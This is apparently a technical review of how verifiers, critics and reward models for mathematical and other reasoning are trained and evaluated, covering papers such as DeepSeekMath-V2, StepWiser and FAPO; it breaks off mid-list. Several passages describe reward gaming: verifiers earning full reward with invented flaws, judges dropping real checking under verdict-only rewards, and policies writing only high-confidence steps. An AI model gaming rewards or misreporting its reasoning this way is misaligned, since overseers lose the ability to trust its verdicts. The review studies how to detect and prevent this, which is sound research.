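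Before training, the model gave nearly everything a high rating. Afterwards it separated right from wrong answers much better and could often detect when both answers were wrong, a case in which majority voting fails. But the comparisons used Qwen3-8B without further training as the baseline and included no critic trained by imitation on the same data. So the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can train a useful critic, but not that it works better than SFT. Garg and colleagues also removed proof problems and labelled solutions by final answer, so the experiment tests the detection of subtle flaws less directly than the paper's phrase "subtle errors" suggests.

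The third comparison changes the least. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to choose between two responses on many kinds of task. A larger Qwen model wrote eight candidate judgements for each example, and the team kept those with the right verdict. They then added what they call a policy-gradient loss, keeping the data and base model fixed. Adding the loss raised the judge's score on RewardBench, a set of preference tests covering chat, safety and reasoning, by 0.6 to 1.5 points from a baseline of 89.5, depending on the version of the loss.

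Those gains have little bearing on reinforcement learning, despite the name. The judge never writes its own analyses during this training, and the added loss applies only to the verdict token in the fixed texts. In its simplest form, it is just the SFT term for that token counted a second time. The best version, a margin loss, is

$$\max\left(0,\; 10 - \log p_{\text{right}} + \log p_{\text{wrong}}\right),$$

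which pushes the right verdict to be about 22,000 times as probable as a wrong one. That makes it a relative of PRISM's ranking loss. It also raised the average over four benchmarks by 2.2 points, mostly because of one of them, while the other two versions changed the average by −0.4 and +0.1. What the ablation does suggest is that ordinary SFT gives the verdict too little weight among all the other tokens.

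### When imitation does as well

The case for imitation comes from other tasks. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on a card game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Models trained on answers alone failed almost completely when the Sokoban instructions renamed the moves. The team traced this failure to training prompts that never varied, and varying the prompts fixed most of the problem. Adding written reasoning to the training examples helped with harder problems. When the card game used numbers larger than any in training, Qwen's success rate was 2% after training on answers alone, 84% after training with varied prompts and written reasoning, and 69% after reinforcement learning.

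The combination matched or beat reinforcement learning in almost every setting. One exception was Llama with five cards, where it solved 23% of problems and reinforcement learning solved 37%. Imitation was enough to pass on a skill, but it depended on a capable teacher, as it did for ThinkPRM. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the team had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions.

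The jump in performance on the card game is evidence that writing out the reasoning helps, though the model was solving problems rather than judging solutions. A program could also check every answer exactly, whereas Monte Carlo step labels are noisy. The remedy for fixed prompts probably matters less for a PRM, because its instructions rarely change. Training a discriminator on solutions by many different policies would be a closer equivalent.

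Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to diagnose faults in the settings and logs of model-training runs, a task somewhat closer to finding flaws. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.309 on the hard test set before training. SFT on ideal answers raised this to 0.828, and 60 steps of GRPO afterwards raised it only to 0.830. GRPO without SFT reached just 0.325. On the main group of hard tasks, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100, with a confidence interval that included zero. On tasks with altered wording and parameters, it added 0.33 points.

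The experiment used one small model, one training seed, a short GRPO run and perfect examples for SFT. Perfect critiques of subtle mathematical flaws are much harder to get, so SFT would probably leave more room for improvement there. Sagtani and Garg's explanation may still apply, though. After SFT, most of the remaining mistakes were systematic, meaning the model got the same score on every attempt at the task, and GRPO can't learn from a group of responses with equal rewards.

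StepWiser's training ran into the same problem. GRPO had the critic write four checks of each chunk, and as the critic became more predictable, all four often ended in the same verdict. Progress stopped after about 200 steps until the team changed the algorithm to preserve more variety. If a critic catches a given flaw with probability $p$, the chance that a group of four contains both verdicts is

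$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 88%, at $p = 0.05$ it is 19%, and at $p = 0.01$ it is 4%. A flaw that the critic almost never notices therefore provides almost no training signal for reinforcement learning. An example written by a stronger model can still teach the critic to look for that flaw, if the example passes the filter. Imitation may be more useful for introducing a new kind of check, and reinforcement learning for getting the critic to make a check reliably when it already does so occasionally.

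### The effect of balance and labels

The most striking results in StepWiser come from changing the training data. Besides the ratio rule, Xiong and colleagues tried the usual hard rule and a combined rule, which adds a bonus or penalty based on how much the chunk changes the chance of success. They also trained critics without balancing the two classes. The table gives average ProcessBench scores for the 7B models.

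| Labels | Imitation, bare verdict | Reinforcement learning, analysis, unbalanced | Reinforcement learning, analysis, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | 38.9 | 40.0 | 53.8 |
| Ratio rule | 35.7 | 47.9 | 60.5 |
| Combined rule | 39.7 | 49.4 | 61.9 |

With hard labels and unbalanced data, a critic trained by reinforcement learning to write out its analysis scored about one point higher than a model trained by imitation to give only a verdict. Balancing the same data added almost 14 points. The critic trained on unbalanced data had become lenient. On GSM8K, it accepted 94% of sound solutions but found the first error in only 31.5% of flawed ones. Reinforcement learning did not by itself prevent the bias that supervised PRMs show. Better labels added another 7 to 8 points for critics trained on balanced data but did little or nothing for the models trained by imitation, so the effects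 of these factors depend on one another.

Good data can also make up for the lack of both other factors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B writes no analysis and learned by imitation, but it scored between 70.5 and 73.5 on ProcessBench thanks to its large, filtered set of step labels. The best StepWiser critic scored 61.9, or 64.1 with a majority vote over eight checks. However, the Qwen PRM also had the advantage of a base model specialised in mathematics.

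Of the three factors, data quality has the strongest support. Several independent teams have found large effects, and class balancing alone accounted for 12 to 14 points in StepWiser. There is moderate evidence that a written analysis helps models of about 7 billion parameters or more, mainly by finding errors that a bare verdict misses. The evidence that reinforcement learning trains better discriminators than imitation is weaker and comes largely from StepWiser, whose comparison also changed the prompt format and possibly the class balance. The differences were much smaller when the discriminators guided a 7B policy on MATH-500. Accuracy was 73.3% without a discriminator, 76.7% with the imitation-trained bare-verdict model and 79.0% with the critic trained by reinforcement learning.

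## How is a verifier taught to name real flaws?

When a verifier's reward depends only on its verdict, mistakes in its analysis don't lower the reward. This matters most for flawed proofs. A verifier may learn that proofs of a certain kind tend to be wrong. It can then give such a proof a low score, identify a sound line as the error, and still receive the full reward. Anyone who uses that analysis to repair the proof will start in the wrong place.

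*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Zongqi Wang et al., 2026) measured how often models give a flawed critique when they correctly judge which of two chat responses is better. It counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the main points of a human critique of the same responses well enough. Among correct verdicts, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter reward model's came with a flawed critique. *R-Align* (2026) calls this "spurious correctness". A random guess between two responses is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasons. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may have been valid objections that the human didn't make.

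### A reward with three factors

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to close the loophole for mathematical proofs. The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the proofs. Its proofs tended to be short and error-prone, so the team had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample:

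- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

A proof that relies on a result from a paper without proving it can't score 1. That rule is stricter than ordinary mathematical practice, but it leaves less room for misquoted theorems.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and writes an analysis followed by a score $s'$. If $s$ is the expert's score, the score reward is

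$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

In the first version of the training, the total reward was this number multiplied by a format reward, which was 1 if the response contained the required phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the task is to find all real solutions of the school equation and prove that there are no others. The four-line solution misses $x=3$, so an expert would presumably score it 0. The verifier also scores it 0, but falsely claims that the first line is wrong because $2x-6$ does not equal $2(x-3)$. It still receives the maximum reward, $1 \times (1-|0-0|) = 1$.

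Shao and colleagues therefore added a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and rates the analysis. Experts first rated analyses by the initial verifier, and the team trained the meta-verifier by reinforcement learning to reproduce their ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the flaws it names are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its score doesn't fit the flaws or its wording is inaccurate. The verifier's new reward is

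$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The table applies both rewards to five possible analyses of the four lines, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Analysis | Score given | Old reward | Meta-verifier's rating | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the division | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Objects to the division and the factoring | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
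| Objects only to the factoring | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls the division a minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds no flaw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A real meta-verifier will sometimes accept an invented flaw. If it gave full marks to one in ten, the third analysis would earn 0.1 on average, still far below what it earned before.

The last row follows from the rubric, under which the meta-verifier treats an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. The meta-verifier checks only the flaws listed in the analysis. The score reward is meant to account for missed flaws, but it doesn't always catch them. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it omits a small case. A verifier that overlooks that case but points out another genuine omission, and also gives 0.5, earns the full reward.

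The new reward also changes a verifier's best response when a proof is probably flawed but the verifier can't find the flaw. Suppose a proof has a 90% chance of deserving a 0 and a 10% chance of deserving a 1. Under the old reward, a score of 0 with an invented flaw earned 0.9 on average. Under the new one it earns nothing, while accepting the proof earns 0.1. The best choice under the rubric as written is to give a 0 and name no flaw, which earns 0.45 because the meta-verifier takes off only half for the mismatch. The new reward therefore discourages invented flaws without encouraging the verifier to accept proofs that are probably flawed.

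### Did the analyses improve?

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so the added factor evidently changed the verifier's reasons but not its verdicts. The constant accuracy also suggests that the verifier didn't become much more lenient, though Shao and colleagues don't report false positives and false negatives separately.

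However, the meta-verifier gave those ratings, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them. Even on proofs the verifier hadn't seen, the ratings would go up if it had partly learned to write objections that the meta-verifier tends to accept, whether or not they were correct. Expert ratings of the analyses before and after the change would show whether they had improved, but the paper doesn't include any.

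The averages probably understate the change in analyses that report flaws, because an analysis that finds no flaw and gives a score of 1 normally gets the top rating automatically. If half of the analyses were like this, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

### Teaching the prover to check itself

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier as the reward model for a proof generator. They had noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tends to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily finds flaws in it. So they made the self-assessment part of the reward:

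$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z).$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the score reward for the self-assessment multiplied by its meta-verification rating. If the generator submits the four-line proof and rates it perfect, it gets 0. If it reports that the division loses a solution and scores itself 0, it gets 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1, so the generator is rewarded for reporting a flaw but gets about four times as much reward for fixing it.

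The verifier supplies both the proof's score and the standard for judging the self-assessment, so a flaw it misses is rewarded twice. If it accepted the four lines, a generator that called them perfect would receive the full reward of 1.

### How the system labels new proofs

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. Experts took longer and longer to provide them. At first, the team gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof as a guide to possible flaws. Later it automated the whole process:

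1. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes $m$ separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the label is 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

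The paper doesn't give the values of $n$, $m$ and $k$, so this example uses 8, 5 and 2. Of eight analyses of the four-line proof, four accept it, three object to the division and one objects to the factoring. All four objections come with a score of 0. Five checks of each objection confirm the three about the division and reject the one about the factoring. That leaves three valid analyses with a score of 0, more than the required two, so the label is 0.

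The rule does not assign a low score without valid support. If several valid analyses give a proof 0.5 and a single mistaken one gives it 0, no valid analysis supports the lowest score, so the proof gets no automatic label.

How well this works depends on how often a single analysis catches the flaw. If the chance is 20% and the analyses are independent, at least two of eight will catch it 50% of the time, and the proof gets the right label. In 34% of cases exactly one does, and the proof is either sent to an expert or discarded. In the remaining 17% none does, and the flawed proof gets the label 1. With 64 analyses, this almost never happens. More sampling therefore catches more flaws, whereas under the hard Monte Carlo rule it gave a wrong step more chances to pass as correct.

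However, more sampling also produces more mistaken objections. Suppose that 1% of the analyses of a sound proof invent a flaw that the meta-verifier confirms. With 64 analyses, at least one such objection appears 47% of the time, so $k=1$ would mislabel nearly half of all sound proofs. Requiring three confirmed objections reduces this to under 3%.

A flaw that the verifier almost never catches remains a problem at any realistic sample size. If one analysis in a thousand catches it, all 64 analyses miss it 94% of the time, and the proof enters the training data labelled as sound.

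In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones completely. Shao and colleagues write that spot checks agreed well with the experts' judgement, but they give no figures.

### Why checking a named flaw is easier

The loop relies on the meta-verifier being more dependable than the verifier. The argument for this is that checking a named flaw is easier than finding one. To check the objection that the second line divides by $x-3$, which is zero at $x=3$, one only has to look at that line and substitute 3 for $x$. Finding the flaw means examining every line for every kind of mistake, without knowing whether there is one. A missing case is also hard to notice but easy to confirm once someone has named it. Shao and colleagues add that language models learn to check named flaws from fewer examples than they need for finding them.

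The advantage doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Zongqi Wang and colleagues asked language models whether critiques of chat responses were correct, using 49 examples the team had labelled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73% of them, GPT-5 mini on 49% and GPT-4o mini on 27%. When the models instead compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique, accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is tiny, and the team only prompted these models, without training them for the task. Still, the main weakness of a consoling message is a matter of taste, and checking a critique is probably easy only where the flaw it names can be shown to exist, as a division by zero can.

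### Who graded the results

The final model both writes and checks proofs. Its published results are impressive, but they come from two different kinds of grader.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points | Experts |
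| IMO-ProofBench (60 problems) | Ahead of DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, "competitive" on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 in-house contest problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| Olympiad shortlist 2024 (31 problems) | Better proofs after repeated self-revision | Its own verifier |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The expert-graded results are much stronger evidence than the results on the in-house problems, where the verifier compared a generator trained to score well with it against two models that had no such training. The higher scores it gave that generator are therefore hard to interpret. The IMO-ProofBench comparison also has a weakness, because DeepSeek's experts graded only DeepSeek's model and the other scores came from the benchmark's own publication.

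The contest results also required a lot of computing. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs to address the objections, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 analyses. According to Shao and colleagues, every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64, and on the others the model could usually identify what was wrong with its own attempt.

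If a verifier invents fewer flaws, it can check a proof many times without rejecting almost every sound one. Suppose a proof must pass 64 independent checks. If the verifier wrongly objects to a sound proof 5% of the time, only about 4% of sound proofs pass them all. At a rate of 1%, 53% do. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also combines a meta-verifier's reward with repeated checks, all of which a proof must pass, and *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) adapts the reward to checking images.

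None of these contest results isolates the effect of meta-verification. Shao and colleagues don't report on a system trained without it, or on how often the final verifier accepts flawed proofs by other models. The results show that the whole system can produce correct proofs and recognise many of them, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle a subtle flaw in someone else's manuscript.

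### Rewarding the reasons for a preference

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to judges that choose the better of two responses. Most such comparisons have no provable flaw to check, so the team used as its standard the reasons people gave for their preferences in the HelpSteer3 dataset. GPT-5 broke each explanation into separate, concrete points. The judge also lists its reasons, and another language model matches them one to one with the human points.

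One example is a request for short advertisements with a limit of 100, which the human judges took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the judges. o3 found that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini's reasons were the better response's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" label, which o3-mini hadn't verified. o3 matched three of the judges' four points, and o3-mini matched none. Across the benchmark, the two models were about equally good at picking the preferred response, but o3-mini's share of matched human points was only about half of o3's.

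The rationale reward is the average precision of the judge's list, a measure from information retrieval:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, I_k .$$

Here $H$ is the number of human points, $I_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. If there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$. If the second and third match instead, the reward is $(1/2+2/3)/4 \approx 0.29$, so the judge scores higher by putting its most important reasons first. The team multiplies this reward by an outcome reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one.

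The two kinds of reward have opposite weaknesses. The meta-verifier can confirm a flaw that no expert has noticed, but it doesn't penalise omissions. The rationale reward falls with every point on the human list that the judge misses, but it gives no credit for a flaw that isn't on that list.

Binghai Wang and colleagues used the same training pipeline to compare this product with a reward for the verdict alone. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 70.0% to 79.1% and a 30-billion-parameter one from 75.7% to 82.0%. The paper describes both gains as over 7%, but the larger model gained 6.3 percentage points, which is over 7% only in relative terms. In mathematics, the smaller model rose from 78.6% to 91.1%, which would be seven more correct verdicts out of 56, while the larger one stayed at 82.1%.

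Training on the verdict alone made the model's reasons worse, lowering the share of human points they matched from 25% to 21%. The combined reward raised it to 37%. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of the list under the verdict-only reward, and almost disappeared under the combined one. The verdict-only result is the clearest evidence that the loophole occurs in practice, because the model dropped the laborious checking once it no longer affected the reward. On creative writing, where the annotators were different, the combined reward improved the match by only 1.4 points.

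The team also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the model then gave verdicts that contradicted them because the reward didn't connect the two. Both factors are evidently necessary. DeepSeek's formula also needs both, because otherwise an analysis that reports no flaws would never be penalised.

A later comparison by another group was less favourable. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged results over seven benchmarks. The rationale reward tied with the verdict-only reward for one base model (65.9%) and was slightly behind for another (66.6% against 67.4%). However, the rationale reward could use only the 12,000 training examples that had human critiques, while the verdict-only reward used all 60,000, so the result reflects the shortage of human critiques more than the reward itself.

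Li and colleagues get around that shortage by training a helper model on the 12,000 critiques to write checklists for the other examples. Their judge averaged 69.2% and 70.3% with the two base models. When they removed the reward for covering the checklist, the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. Unlike the product, their reward gives a correct verdict 1 point even when its reasons are worthless, and good reasons only add a bonus.

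### Faithful to the source, but wrong

Another way to supervise reasons is to require the model to make an intermediate judgement that has its own label. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this for answers based on search results. For each sentence of an answer, its reward model first judges whether the sentence is faithful (backed up by the supporting documents), then writes a short piece of reasoning, and finally judges whether the sentence is correct.

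Judgements of faithfulness and correctness can differ. In one case, a document states that a seller who fails to deliver owes the buyer three to ten times the price under China's E-Commerce Law, and the answer repeats this. The law sets no such multiple. The model marked the sentence as faithful to the document, explained the legal error and marked the sentence as incorrect. A checker that only compared the answer with its source would have missed the error.

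The training data contain 84,068 labelled sentences, 87% of them correct, from answers to queries on a Tencent search engine. One annotator labelled each sentence's faithfulness, and another then researched whether it was true and wrote down a reason. The team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on these labels and reasons, then continued with reinforcement learning, in which correctness counted twice as much as faithfulness. The team did not reward the reasoning separately, so the method doesn't verify that the stated reason is sound.

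The improvements were modest. The ordinary F1 score for finding incorrect sentences was 0.256 for an outcome reward model, 0.319 for a PRM, 0.338 for the new model after fine-tuning and 0.345 after reinforcement learning. Marking every sentence as incorrect would score about 0.22. Without the written reasoning, the fine-tuned model scored 0.324, so the reasoning added little.

Reinforcement learning on correctness alone gave worse results than fine-tuning, and adding the faithfulness reward wasn't enough to raise the F1 score. The score rose only with an extra reward for catching incorrect sentences and a penalty for missing them, which again suggests that the imbalance between correct and incorrect examples was a problem.

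Ma and colleagues also trained a policy using the model as a reward, together with a second model that judged usefulness. On 94 difficult queries, the number of answers with no wrong sentences rose from 48 to 59, and on 100 questions from a public dataset it rose from 66 to 86. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. For the difficult queries, it was given examples of known wrong answers with the mistakes marked, because it couldn't reliably find them by itself.

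## How are right answers with wrong reasoning caught?

A wrong final answer at least shows that a solution contains a mistake somewhere. A flawed positive gives no such warning, because its answer matches the key. Suppose a model solves the school equation, $x^2-3x=2x-6$, in three lines:

1. Move everything to one side: $x^2-5x-6=0$.
2. Factor: $(x-2)(x-3)=0$.
3. So $x=2$ or $x=3$.

The first line has a sign error, since the constant should be $+6$. The factoring is also wrong, because $(x-2)(x-3)$ multiplies out to $x^2-5x+6$. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right. A reward based only on the final answer gives this solution full marks, so training makes both errors more likely. In the next problem they may not cancel.

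Flawed reasoning can also reach a right answer without errors cancelling out. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine right answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on final answers. The annotators counted 131 flaws. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. Another 21 were "miracle steps", where the correct result appeared abruptly after a derivation that didn't lead to it. When the team made the model answer without any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. The model may therefore have memorised some of the answers.

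Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 problems that the small model had only ever got right this way, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

### How flawed positives help and harm training

*FAPO* (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization; Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how flawed positives affect a policy during reinforcement learning. It defines a flawed positive as a solution with a right answer and at least one invalid step. Read literally, this definition includes a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it.

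With Qwen3-32B as the judge, 20% to 40% of the right answers from three open models had flawed reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers steadily raised its accuracy, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) likewise found that training kept rewarding local errors in a smaller model's right solutions throughout the first 50 updates.

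Flawed positives, which are right answers reached by flawed reasoning, were most common on problems that a model seldom got right. Ding and colleagues argue that rewarding them helps on such problems, because the policy has few sound solutions to learn from and the reward at least steers it towards the right answer. Once the policy can solve a problem soundly, the same reward keeps the flawed methods in use. To test this explanation, they gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME improved more slowly at first than with the ordinary reward, but ended up clearly higher. This fits their explanation, but it is only one comparison with one policy.

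### A detector that has to locate the error

Qwen3-32B was too slow to judge every solution during training, so the team trained a 4-billion-parameter critic by reinforcement learning. It reads the problem, the known answer and the solution, and names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. For a solution with $n$ steps, let $t^*$ be the labelled position of the first error and $\hat t$ the critic's answer. The critic's reward is

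$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\dfrac{|\hat t-t^*|}{n} & \text{if the solution is flawed and the critic reports an error} \\ 1 & \text{if it is sound and the critic reports none} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the version of the problem that asks only for the smallest solution, a critic of the four lines that divide by $x-3$ earns 1 for naming the division and −1 for reporting no error. A critic that objects to the factoring, which is sound, still earns 0.75 because the factoring is next to the division. The reward therefore discourages invented flaws much less than a meta-verifier's rating does. Ding and colleagues argue that partial credit makes training robust to labels that are off by a step.

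Those labels came from Qwen3-32B, which judged solutions by Llama and Qwen models that had reached the right answer. The team kept a solution only if three judgements agreed on where the error was. This removes inconsistent labels, but it can't catch a flaw that all three judgements miss. If Qwen3-32B catches a subtle flaw only 20% of the time, three independent judgements will all miss it 51% of the time, and the solution will enter the data labelled as sound.

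The table shows how well several detectors found flawed positives among the right answers in ProcessBench, which has human labels. The last column gives each detector's score on all of ProcessBench.

| Detector | Flagged solutions that are flawed | Flawed solutions flagged | F1 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 76.6 | 83.5 | 79.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 69.4 | 97.9 | 81.2 | 77.1 |
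| Qwen3-32B | 85.1 | 90.8 | 87.8 | 82.0 |
| FAPO's critic | 87.5 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 83.3 |

Training reduced false alarms rather than misses. Before training, the small model flagged 44 sound solutions for every 100 flawed ones it caught. After training, it flagged 14. Many of the problems the untrained models flagged were trivial, such as an unsimplified fraction. The critic did slightly better than the model that labelled its data. The critic's ProcessBench score may be partly due to the known answer in its prompt, which exposes every solution with a wrong answer. The other columns don't have this problem because they cover only solutions with right answers.

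### How the penalty changes the advantage

During training of the policy, a sound solution earns 1, a wrong answer −1, and a right answer that the critic flags $1-\lambda$. The default is $\lambda=1$, which puts flawed positives at 0. If a share $\alpha$ of a GRPO group is sound and a share $\beta$ is wrong, the mean reward is then $\alpha-\beta$. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, a flawed positive has the advantage

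$$A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{\sigma}.$$

Flawed positives therefore become more likely when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and less likely when sound solutions are in the majority. The table shows the calculation for two groups of eight.

| Group | Reward | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | Answer only | 1.29 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
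| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | FAPO | 2.12 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | Answer only | 0.38 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | FAPO | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The change of sign happens separately for each problem, because a group contains solutions to a single problem. Ding and colleagues describe it as a shift from an early to a late stage of training, but if the policy never finds a sound solution to some problem, FAPO keeps favouring lucky guesses over wrong answers on that problem, however long training lasts.

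### Did the reasoning improve?

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with and without the penalty. The table gives the change from the answer-only policy to the FAPO policy. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Right answers flawed, by Qwen3-32B (%) | Right answers flawed, by people (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 → 42.4 | 15.5 → 7.1 | 4 → 2 |
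| AIME 2025 | 29.5 → 33.5 | 10.9 → 1.7 | 1 → 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 → 53.1 | 45.7 → 42.0 | 10 → 7 |

Accuracy also rose on programming problems, from 28.6% to 33.6%, though the training problems were mathematical. The evidence for better reasoning is weaker than the evidence for better answers. Qwen3-32B had labelled the critic's training data, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid the flaws that Qwen3-32B detects. The human check avoids this problem, but it found 15 flawed solutions out of 60 before training and 9 out of 60 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

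A more detailed reward, the share of steps before the first error, did worse. When Ding and colleagues used it, the policy learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest.

Mang and colleagues replaced the general detector with a reward model that grades each solution against a rubric written for that problem. Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, a model trained on answers alone produced at least one solution with both a right answer and sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems. One trained with the rubrics did so for 62.6%, and its miracle steps were 71% rarer.

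### Flawed positives about images

A model can also reach a right answer after misreading a picture. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model picks the right option in a question about two pairs of magnets but describes two facing south poles as attracting each other.

In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether judge models can catch wrong reasoning behind a right answer. They chose fairly easy image questions that several models consistently got right, then had a model rewrite one of the solutions to contain a single error without changing the final answer. The judge sees both versions and has to choose the better one, so guessing scores 50%. Their benchmark, M-JudgeBench, has 738 of these pairs among its 3,712 items. The table shows how often some of the judges chose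 the version without the error, in percent.

| Judge | Misread image | Invalid inference | Incidental slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 96.8 | 97.5 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3 | 95.4 | 76.6 |
| R1-Reward, a specialised judge | 79.8 | 79.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8 | 58.4 | 41.3 |

Most judges did worst on incidental slips, such as a miscopied symbol or an inconsistent unit. These are the least serious errors, but they leave the two texts almost identical. Seeing the clean version alongside the flawed one makes the planted error much easier to spot, so the high scores don't show that these judges would catch a flawed positive on its own. In another part of the benchmark, where one of two short solutions by the same model had a wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly only 73.6% of the time.

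The team also trained judges on pairs of solutions found by tree search. Adding these pairs to ordinary preference data raised all six judges' overall scores but lowered four judges' process-error scores. This is probably because the pairs contrast correct solutions with wrong ones, so judges learn little from them about flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer.

### The medical case

A blind guess on a four-option question gets the full reward a quarter of the time. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, ran into this problem when they used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter medical model entirely on multiple-choice questions. The model could choose the right letter after illogical or factually incorrect reasoning and get the same accuracy reward as it would for sound reasoning. They don't report how often this happened. They partly blame GRPO, which they say can't distinguish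 between paths to the same answer. But FAPO also uses GRPO and does distinguish between them, so the fault lies in the reward.

Physicians have measured how often GPT-4V, an older model, gives flawed explanations for right answers. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined its answers to image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It chose the right diagnosis or finding 81.6% of the time, against 77.8% for physicians, but 35.5% of its right choices had flawed explanations, most often because it had misunderstood the image. A clinician who trusted those explanations could repeat the misreading with another patient, where it might change the diagnosis.

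### A score that trains no reward model

Catching right answers with wrong reasoning requires some information from outside the training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that no method relying only on the record of a policy's outputs and rewards can guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving correct responses. A trained detector or further tests of the solution can supply the outside information.

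In July 2026, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, proposed such tests for mathematics. Their score, RAFS, needs no answer key. It combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

- how valid an existing verifier finds the steps
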